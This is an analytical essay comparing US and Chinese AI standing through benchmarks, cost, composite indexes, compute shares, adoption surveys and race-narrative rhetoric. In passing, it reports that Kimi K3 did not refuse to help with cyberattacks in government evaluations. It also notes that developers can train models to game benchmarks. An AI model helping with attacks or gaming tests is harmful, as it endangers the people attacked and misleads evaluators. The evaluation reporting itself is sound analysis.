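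CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. It also found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Both models also appear in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which measures lags on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

| Chinese model | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag according to CAISI |
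|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 months (level with Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 8 months (level with GPT-5) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months (level with GPT-5.4) | 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |

CAISI's finding is open to the objection that the US government has an interest in the answer. The technology news site The Decoder wrote that the centre "likely has its own political agenda" and pointed out that the independent Intelligence Index showed a roughly constant gap. CAISI's own chart offers limited support for a widening gap, since tomwong001 found that the American and Chinese lines rose at about the same rate, six to nine months apart.

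Not all of CAISI's findings suit Washington, however. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro almost level with the best American models in mathematics. It also compared the model's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model it could find. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

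CAISI's cybersecurity results were also more favourable to China than an independent estimate. They put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, on a different set of cybersecurity tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute shared the work on Kimi K3, which makes a purely American bias less likely there. The two institutes used a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University to test how well the model could turn software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest levels. Kimi K3 also did not refuse to help with attacks. These tests cover one dangerous skill, so a model could do badly on them and still be excellent at ordinary programming.

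The best evidence on the size of the gap CAISI reported comes from other testers who use questions no developer has seen. Their results are closer to CAISI's estimate of eight months than to the 2.2 months in the table.

### Public and private questions

If a benchmark's questions are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. This is called contamination. Developers can also train a model on similar questions until it does well on the test without becoming much better at anything else.

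*How far behind are open models?* compares eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. Contamination would produce this pattern if it were worse in open models. But the private benchmarks may measure different skills from the public ones, and the comparison uses only about 110 results.

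The two kinds of test can even show different trends. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that the gap was near its widest one month earlier, at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, and narrowed to 2 to 3.5 months in 2026.

Artificial Analysis has gradually moved towards private tests. In September 2026, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because the test had become saturated, meaning that the best models all scored near the maximum and unequal models looked alike. It also gave more weight to hidden questions to prevent gaming.

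Version 5, in October, went further, with tests that have private questions or hidden answers making up 60 percent of the index. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, immediately widened from 3 points to 12, and by December it was 18. Of the 15 extra points, 9 appeared when the index changed and 6 came from models released afterwards. This split is approximate, because a point in version 5 may not be worth the same as a point in the previous version.

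The new version also gives much more weight to long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools such as a computer's command line and decides its own next steps. By Huxiu's count, these complex tasks make up 55 percent of the index. Because both changes came at once, the 9 points could reflect contamination in the old tests, a real weakness of Chinese models at agentic work, or both.

Qi Ruifeng (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, thought the new tests were reasonable because programming and long independent work now matter most. He also noted that Kimi had fallen from fourth under the old version to twelfth. The new tests explain only part of that fall. When version 5 launched, six American models were ahead of Kimi with scores of 50 or more, and several stronger American models have come out since.

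Private questions do not always favour American models. FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark in the new index, has 132 programming tasks from real projects and measures whether each project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. DoNews reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7 percent. If all tasks count equally, the gap is about three tasks, so the two models are roughly level. Gemini was 18 points ahead on the full index, however.

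### Different skills, different gaps

An index hides how the gap varies between skills. Epoch estimates that open-weight models are behind by four months overall, six to seven months in cybersecurity, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

The choice of index also shaped one forecast of when open-weight models would catch up. Their lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since 2024. In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin (2026) of the software company Doubleword drew a straight line through that lag in June 2026 and found that it reached zero on December 3, 2026. He doubted the result because when he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement on the index had come from coding. On December 3, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days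 behind.

A test that separated the best models of 2023 may be too easy to separate those of 2026, so SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divides the history of language models into eras and uses different benchmarks for each. A long-running trend must therefore either combine results from different tests or rely on old ones that have become too easy.

METR, a research organisation, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. With closed models doubling their time horizon every 5.5 months, this can be turned into a ratio of task lengths:

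ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

A closed model could therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as an open one. Mozilla grouped models by openness rather than country, so its comparison measures China's position only indirectly.

Mozilla also found that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Dborin's example is a good reason not to trust that forecast much.

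Testing in Chinese could shift the results in the other direction. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy for information technology, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic abilities and could do better on tasks in Chinese. The January 2026 version of the Intelligence Index used tests in English, so its scores would not have reflected any such advantage. A Chinese company choosing a model for customer service would need a ranking based on tests in Chinese.

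### Cost per task

A slightly weaker model may still be the better choice if it costs much less. Companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, but a low price per token can mislead if a model needs many tokens to finish its work:

cost per task = price per token × tokens used

In July 2026, Artificial Analysis calculated the average cost of a task in its index for several models.

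| Model | Country | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | $0.04 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | $1.80 |

The two cheaper Chinese models had a large price advantage, but Kimi K3, a stronger model, cost almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, up from $4 for K2.6. Kimi K3 used 21 percent fewer output tokens than K2.6, but its output still cost about three times as much.

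By December, Huxiu was arguing that China's price advantage had almost disappeared. GLM-5.4 scored 42 on the Intelligence Index at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. But this comparison uses only one expensive Chinese model, and in July prices differed by a factor of more than 20 among Chinese models alone. The December costs also come from version 5, which has longer tasks, so they can't be used to measure how much more expensive Z.ai's models have become since July.

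### Counting notable models

Counts of notable models don't rely on benchmarks, but they depend on the judgement of Epoch AI's staff. Stanford HAI's count for 2025 included 30 Chinese models, while Epoch's capabilities index had none at the frontier that year. The two results are compatible because a model can be notable without being at the frontier.

Any such list would be much shorter if it included only models that were better than every earlier open model. Of the 324 open models yaroslavvb tracked, only 23 met that standard.

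Analysts must also decide what counts as one model. Between February and April 2026, Alibaba released at least five versions of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 that have separate entries in Epoch's capabilities data. An analyst could count them as five models, two generations or one family. A country whose companies release many versions would gain most from counting each version separately.

Assigning a model to a country can be just as uncertain. Epoch listed London-based Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom in its 2025 data, but under the United States alone in its May 2026 data.

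## Computing power, adoption and the single national score

Which country leads in AI depends on whether one counts papers, patents, researchers or models, so some organisations weight and add several indicators to produce a single score, called a composite index. The best known for AI is Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, which covers 36 countries. In its 2025 edition the United States scored 78.60 out of 100, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China*. In July 2026 a Chinese government institute published its own index, in which the United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49. The American scores are almost identical, but China's is 64 percent higher in the second index.

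### How Stanford builds its score

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, explain the calculation for the previous edition, which had 42 indicators in eight groups called pillars. They first put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

In 2023, private investors put $67.22 billion into American AI companies and $7.76 billion into Chinese ones. If the lowest country received almost nothing, the United States scores 100 on this indicator and China about 12. The tool scores each pillar as a weighted average of its indicators, and the total as a weighted average of the pillars. Four senior members of Stanford's AI Index team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median.

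| Pillar | Main contents | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Papers, citations, patents, models, shared software | 28.6% |
| Economy | Investment, new companies, hiring, skills | 22.9% |
| Infrastructure | Supercomputers, chip exports, internet speed | 17.1% |
| Policy and governance | National strategy, laws, mentions in parliament | 11.4% |
| Responsible AI | Conference submissions on ethics and safety | 5.7% |
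| Education | Degree programmes in English | 5.7% |
| Public opinion | Social media posts about AI | 5.7% |
| Diversity | Gender balance of AI talent | 2.9% |

An indicator's share of the total score is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight, and some of these shares are odd. Notable models account for 3.7 percent, the same as the speed of a typical internet connection. Whether a government has a national AI strategy, a yes-or-no question, accounts for 4.4 percent. Papers, citations and patents together account for 15 percent.

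The weights also reflect both importance and data quality. The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries poorly. About a tenth of the score comes from LinkedIn, a networking site with little presence in mainland China. If a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool uses the median of all countries.

The 2025 edition has only 23 indicators in seven pillars, with education, workforce and diversity merged into a single talent pillar, according to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*. The American lead grew to 42 points, from 30 in the previous edition. Some of that increase may come from the change in indicators, so it is weak evidence that China fell further behind. Stanford HAI plans another update by the end of 2026.

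### What happens when the weights change

Suppose country A scores 100 for research and 40 for investment, while country B scores 50 and 100.

| Weights (research : investment) | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 70 | 75 |
| 60 : 40 | 76 | 70 |

Moving a tenth of the weight from investment to research puts A ahead, although nothing has changed in either country.

Fattorini and colleagues warn that their rankings depend heavily on the weights, and their tool has sliders that let users set their own. They also publish three narrower indexes, which offer a partial test of how much the weights matter because each leaves out most of the indicators. For 2023, the United States led China by 79.20 to 53.08 in innovation and by 59.27 to 27.09 in economic competitiveness. It also ranked first in policy and public engagement, with the United Kingdom second. Any weighted average of these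 three scores would therefore put the United States first.

Individual indicators and their weights can still reverse the order. In the tool's data for 2023, China granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States, but the United States produced 61 notable models to China's 15. If the lowest country has close to zero on both indicators, China scores 100 for patents and about 25 for models, while the United States scores about 34 and 100. With the tool's weights of 8 for patents and 9 for models, the United States has the higher weighted average, by 69 to 60. With weights of 10 and 8, China leads by 67 to 63.

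Reversing the ranking in the full index would take a much larger change. By the same approximation, a user would have to raise the weight on patents from 3 percent of the total to about a third, keeping the other weights in proportion to one another. Few people would defend that choice, so the American lead in this index is fairly robust, though its size is sensitive to the weights.

### The Chinese index

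The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a government research institute, presented its Global AI Innovation Index at a conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. People's Daily Online (2026) reported that the United States has ranked first in all seven years of the index and China second for the past six.

The two indexes show opposite trends in the American lead. In the Chinese index, the lead shrank from 22 points in 2023 to 20 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. In Stanford's index, it grew by 12 points between the 2023 and 2024 data. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) reports that the later edition both extended the data and refined the indicators, so readers cannot tell from the totals how much of that rise happened in the real world.

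The choice of indicators probably explains some of the disagreement. The Chinese institute found that China had narrowed the gap by more than 10 points in its share of data centres, AI patents per person, influential models and open-source activity. It also found that China still trailed in highly cited papers at leading conferences and in its stock of computing power, and that the gap in venture capital was widening. An index that gave more weight to venture capital would show a less favourable trend for China.

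The order is more credible because a Chinese government institute also ranks the United States first. The institute could benefit from showing that China needs more research funding, but it has no obvious reason to invent an American lead.

### Shares of computing power

Both indexes include computing power, or compute, which developers need to train AI models and run them for customers. It is probably the best single input for comparing nations, because chips are physical goods that leave records of sales, shipments and electricity use. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI.

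| Estimate | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Europe 2031 | Power capacity of chips by owner | – | about 11% |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of known computing clusters | about 75% | 15% |

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, combines customs records with figures on domestic production, so it includes the chips China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses a different Epoch AI database, which covers who owns the chips, and measures them in gigawatts. Older or less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work, so a country that relies on them will have a larger share in gigawatts than in computing power.

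The oldest estimate in the table, from Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, adds up individual clusters, so it depends on which ones researchers can find. A Federal Reserve (2026) note that uses Epoch AI's data treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is hard to observe from outside.

Smuggling is the largest known uncertainty in estimates of China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. If the rest of China's stock is held fixed, this range would put China's share of the world total between about 9 and 17 percent. Even at the top of the range, the United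 States would have about four times as much computing power as China.

Some of the evidence for smuggling comes from comparing two countries' records of the same trade. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade records can also differ for innocent reasons.

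China's own chips do not yet close the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Because sites differ this much in capacity, the number of data centres is a poor measure of a country's computing power. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this kind of count gives a site like Horinger the same weight as Colossus 2.

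Rented computing power complicates the comparison further. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, a count by location credits Malaysia and a count by owner credits whoever bought them, even though the Chinese company can use them to train a model. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use.

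None of these estimates shows how much of the capacity is in use. The totals in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* are based on company accounts, disclosures, analysts and media reports about chips that manufacturers have sold or delivered, so a chip waiting for a power connection counts the same as one that runs all day. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also found that many chips in use do work unrelated to frontier models. A national total is therefore closer to an upper limit on the computing power a country could devote to its best models than to a measure of how much it does devote to them.

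### Why more compute does not mean proportionally better models

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China by Epoch AI's main estimate, yet the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by months. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

Anthropic said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributed the statement to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) quoted Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

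If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 32,000 of them could complete 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is less than 2 percent of the 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's figures imply for China, so chip shortages alone cannot prevent a Chinese company from training one model on this scale. They can still limit how many experiments its researchers run to find better algorithms, and how many customers it can serve.

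In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) saw the figure as bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters. A reader replied that Anthropic's wording was consistent with its most capable models having used more than 10^26 operations, since "most" may leave out the strongest models.

The disclosure also casts doubt on efficiency comparisons. The Chinese institute divided models' scores by their training compute and found that leading Chinese models were 30.4 percent more efficient than the American average. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so the calculation has to rely on estimates. If the American models used 23 percent less compute than the institute assumed, the Chinese advantage would disappear.

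Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of progress. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss is better. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's results for this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But pretraining loss misses whatever the model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Two countries' models could therefore have the same loss and differ greatly in what they can do.

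### Ding's case for diffusion

All these measures cover only the ability to build AI, but Jeffrey Ding considers its diffusion more important for long-run growth. He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity raise growth only after many industries have adopted them, which takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers.

His main evidence is historical. In the late nineteenth century the United States trailed Europe in much of advanced science, but it spread new machinery through its industries more widely and became the leading economic power. After the Second World War the Soviet Union invested heavily in science and had some famous successes, but its factories were slow to adopt new technology and its growth faltered. Ding finds that China, too, does much better on indicators of innovation than of diffusion.

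Two cases are too few to separate the effect of diffusion from other differences between these economies. The United States also had abundant land and high immigration, and the Soviet Union had central planning. Still, in both cases a ranking by scientific achievement would have been a poor guide to later growth.

AI might also break the pattern because, unlike electricity, it already does some of the research that improves it. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more of the work on algorithms. A small lead in invention could then grow quickly, before a rival had time to benefit from wider adoption. Ding's argument depends mainly on whether this happens, and the historical cases are not enough to settle that.

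### How many firms use AI?

Testing Ding's argument on AI requires comparable figures for adoption, and even those for the United States vary by a factor of four.

| Source | Who answered | US adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | Businesses | 17–20% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals, on generative AI for work | about 41% |
| Executive survey, November 2025 to January 2026 | Senior executives | 78% |

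Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives the Census range, and Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) gives the figure for individuals. Allen notes that the Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025, which makes the newest figures hard to compare with earlier ones. The highest figure, in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, comes from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

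Firm size could explain much of the difference, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 500 workers each, and that 9 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI. Then 17 percent of firms use AI, but 74 percent of workers work for a firm that does. The wording of the question also matters, since an executive may count a few employees' use of a chatbot as adoption.

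Neither figure is a good measure of how deeply firms use AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report from the same executive survey that top executives use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and that a quarter do not use it at all. Firms have also seen little impact from it so far. This fits Ding's view that the benefits of a general-purpose technology come long after people first try it.

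The definition of adoption can decide whether China or the United States ranks first. In July 2024, Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Companies Lead World in AI Adoption Rate* reported a survey of 1,600 people who make decisions about AI at companies around the world. China led in the share of companies using generative AI, by 83 to 65 percent, but the United States led in the share that had fully implemented it, by 24 to 19 percent. The survey is now old, and people in charge of AI are more likely than others to work at companies that use it. Comparing its Chinese figure with the Census Bureau's American one would show an enormous Chinese lead, almost all of it due to the choice of surveys.

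Sales figures avoid the problem of vague survey questions, but they depend on price as well as usage. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese institute reports that leading Chinese models cost about a quarter as much per token as comparable American ones. If all the revenue came from selling tokens at those prices, Chinese usage would be about 40 percent of the American companies' total. The true figure could be quite different, because the revenue includes other products, and neither number covers free use or open-weight models that customers run on their own computers.

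The institute says that China shipped 88.7 percent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025. This figure shows where companies make the robots, but not how many Chinese factories use them or what the robots accomplish there, so it can't substitute for a measure of adoption.

### Proposals for better indicators

Better national comparisons would require governments and companies to publish data they now keep private or do not collect. Fattorini and colleagues wanted to include the share of businesses that use AI, but the surveys covered too few countries. They also asked national statistical offices for the number of AI graduates, but some offices sent incomplete data or never replied. Other researchers and companies have proposed measures of what happens inside AI laboratories.

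| Proposal | What someone would have to disclose |
|---|---|
| Business adoption, AI graduates and public spending on AI (Fattorini and colleagues) | Governments: comparable yearly surveys, education records and AI budgets |
| Data centre capacity (Fattorini and colleagues) | Governments or operators: the size and location of data centres |
| Training compute, with a lower reporting threshold (Anthropic) | Developers: operations used to train each large model |
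| Pretraining loss over time (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Developers: test results for each new base model |
| AI's share of AI research, oversight of AI agents, and use of compute (Anthropic) | Developers: internal records, open to outside evaluators |
| Compute by type of work (Dean and Larsen) | Developers: logs of chip time, with a published summary |

The adoption survey would be the easiest to arrange. The executive survey already covers four countries, and asking the same questions of a similar sample in China would allow a direct comparison with the United States. Testing Ding's argument would also require questions about how many workers use AI and what it has changed, since the share of firms using AI is, on its own, a poor measure of diffusion.

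Training compute is simple to report but is becoming a weaker guide to capability. Anthropic once supported 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish says the higher figure could miss capable models. A list of models above either threshold would therefore undercount the capable models of a country whose companies used training compute unusually efficiently.

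Loss is a closer measure of capability, but comparing it across companies would require every developer to test its models on the same text, because some texts are easier to predict than others. The comparison would also need another measure for the second stage of training.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the share of AI research work that AI now does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. It also gives a first set of figures for Anthropic itself. The share of research work done by AI is the most relevant measure for the reply to Ding, because it would show whether one country's laboratories were starting to speed up their own progress.

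*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for reporting how compute is used. Each company would record the chip type, duration and purpose of every job it runs, then publish how much compute went to research on new capabilities, to customers and to other work. The split matters for national comparisons. If American companies used 20 percent of their compute for such research and Chinese companies used 66 percent, a sevenfold American lead in total compute would shrink to about twofold in research compute.

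Dean and Larsen designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI development, not to rank countries. They concede that the basic version would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but they argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. American and Chinese companies would have to let auditors see records that their rivals would want. Current estimates rely on customs data and chip sales largely because using them requires no such permission.

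## How rankings enter the argument for an AI race

American officials and companies often cite China's progress in AI when they argue for more research money, tighter limits on chip exports or lighter regulation. Many of them rely on a race narrative, in which AI development is a contest that one nation will win. The argument requires some evidence about which nation is ahead, but the people who make it often don't name an indicator.

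### Claims of leadership in official documents

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that the US Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications", but they did not list the areas or applications or give figures for either. They asked for $40 billion for AI research and about $35 billion for American chip factories.

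In the report's chapter on intellectual property, the NSCAI noted that China's patent office had received about three times as many applications for inventions in 2019 as the American office. That count covers all technologies, not just AI. For AI, the commission wrote that China was "frequently identified" as the leader in domestic applications, one of the measures most favourable to China. It also cited China's lead in applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, a route to protection in many countries. This is a harder test, but the count again covers all technologies.

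The commission's best-known forecast, in the *Final Report Executive Summary*, is that China could surpass the United States as the world's AI leader "in the next decade if current trends do not change". Axios' headline, *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), changed "surpass" to "dominate" and made American investment the only condition. The commission did not choose an indicator for its forecast, so nobody can say whether it is coming true. China had passed the United States in the number of AI papers before the commission began work, while the best models still come from American companies. Nine months before the report, CSET had urged policymakers to ask what definition and data such comparisons were based on.

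The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race", opens by claiming that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). An ecosystem could mean companies, models, chips or users, and the plan's introduction does not say how to measure one or which country has the largest now.

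In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as skilled people. The commission's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) argued that a lead in key technologies would tip the balance of power. Its *Two Loops* (March 2026) used benchmarks as an indicator of who leads. It reported that the best American models kept a narrow lead on key benchmarks, helped by greater computing power, though the gap had shrunk sharply over the previous year. But it also argued that China could win through wide adoption of its open models, in which case benchmark scores would be the wrong measure.

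Arguments on Capitol Hill about an AI race do not always cite a measure of who leads. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports two responses from 2026 that cited none. Both came after Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel there with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI rules. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, accused Sanders of "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

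China's government has used rankings too. In its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of world leadership by 2030, it said that China was already second in the world in published papers and patents granted, but still lagged in original research, core algorithms and advanced chips. The plan's aim of building a "first-mover advantage" soon reached Western debates. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) quoted it on a slide in *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperation.

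A later Chinese plan, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, sets a target for adoption. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and, according to Transformer, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. These public plans are poor evidence that China's government has organised its policy around reaching AGI first, though they cannot rule out a secret programme.

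A figure's meaning can also change when it is used in a policy argument. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* supports its account of innovation in Chinese laboratories with the figure that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at top conferences such as NeurIPS in 2022. That share is consistent with a count by country of first degree, but only 27 or 28 percent of that year's elite sample worked in China.

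Spending figures are just as easy to misread. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He was then head of Scale AI, an American company that had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Yet in Stanford HAI's data for 2023, private investors put almost nine times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones. Both statements could be true if Wang meant government or military spending, but a listener would need to know which kind of spending he meant before deciding which country was behind.

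### What people concluded from DeepSeek

On January 20, 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model only four months earlier, with o1. Within a week, R1 had triggered a sell-off in technology shares, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Trump described the release as a wake-up call for American industry.

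David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, concluded that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks said had "hamstrung American AI companies". Trump cancelled it on the day R1 came out. The timing gives Sacks's claim little support, because Biden's order, which required companies to report on safety, had been in force for nearly a year when OpenAI became the first to release a reasoning model. R1 showed that a Chinese company could follow quickly, but not that the order had slowed American companies down.

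Others cited DeepSeek to defend restrictions on chip exports. At a debate that IT Brief New Zealand covered, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, who had said that money was never the problem but "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were. She took this as proof that the restrictions gave the United States an advantage. An opponent of the restrictions could reply that DeepSeek had built an excellent model, R1, despite them. Settling the matter would require knowing how good R1 would have been with unlimited chips.

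As a third lesson, Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from the release of o1 which approach worked, so the American advance helped DeepSeek catch up. On this view, a country will find it hard to keep a lead in AI, whatever its domestic rules.

The demand to beat China predates R1. The day after the inauguration, before most of Washington had noticed the model, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post with the words "America Must Win the AI War" and a five-point plan. Transformer traces the argument to 2017, when the Chinese development plan came out. That year, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

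### The public thinks China is ahead

In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults which country was more advanced in developing AI. According to its report *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36 percent chose China, 12 percent chose the United States, 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. Among those who named a single leader, three in four named China.

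On July 23, the day the results came out, Trump said, "We're leading China," the South China Morning Post reported in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (2026). People in much of the world also regarded China as the leading AI power, according to a poll by the British firm Public First described in *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026).

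The Pew Research Center (2026) questionnaire does not define "more advanced", so people may have had different things in mind. China leads in papers and patents, for example, and the United States in computing power and the best models. The question was about developing AI, and models are probably the closest measure of that. By that measure, the 12 percent who chose the United States were right, although Stanford HAI's report that spring supported the 18 percent who saw rough equality.

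People who think their country is behind do not seem to be the ones who care most about catching up, judging by Pew's figures for groups of respondents.

| Group | China is ahead | US is ahead | Very or extremely important that the US leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 36% | 12% | 43% |
| Men | 31% | 18% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 7% | 36% |
| Republicans and leaners | 30% | 17% | 54% |
| Democrats and leaners | 43% | 9% | 34% |

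Women and Democrats are more likely than men and Republicans to think China is ahead, yet less likely to think American leadership is very important. These are group averages, so they cannot show how the two opinions are related in individuals. But they give little support to the idea that people want a race because they believe China is ahead.

### The argument against slowing down

The race narrative matters for AI safety because its supporters use it to oppose rules, testing and pauses. Their case has several parts, and *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates out some of the premises. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs as follows:

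- The first state to build AI far more capable than people could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough to let it dominate the world.
- China is close enough to get there first if the United States slows down.
- Safety rules would slow American developers more than Chinese ones.
- An authoritarian government with such a system would be a greater danger than American companies working under light oversight.

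Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential version of this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, and argued that a comfortable lead would give American developers time to make dangerous systems safe before a rival caught up. Someone who fears advanced AI could therefore support racing now to have the option of slowing down later.

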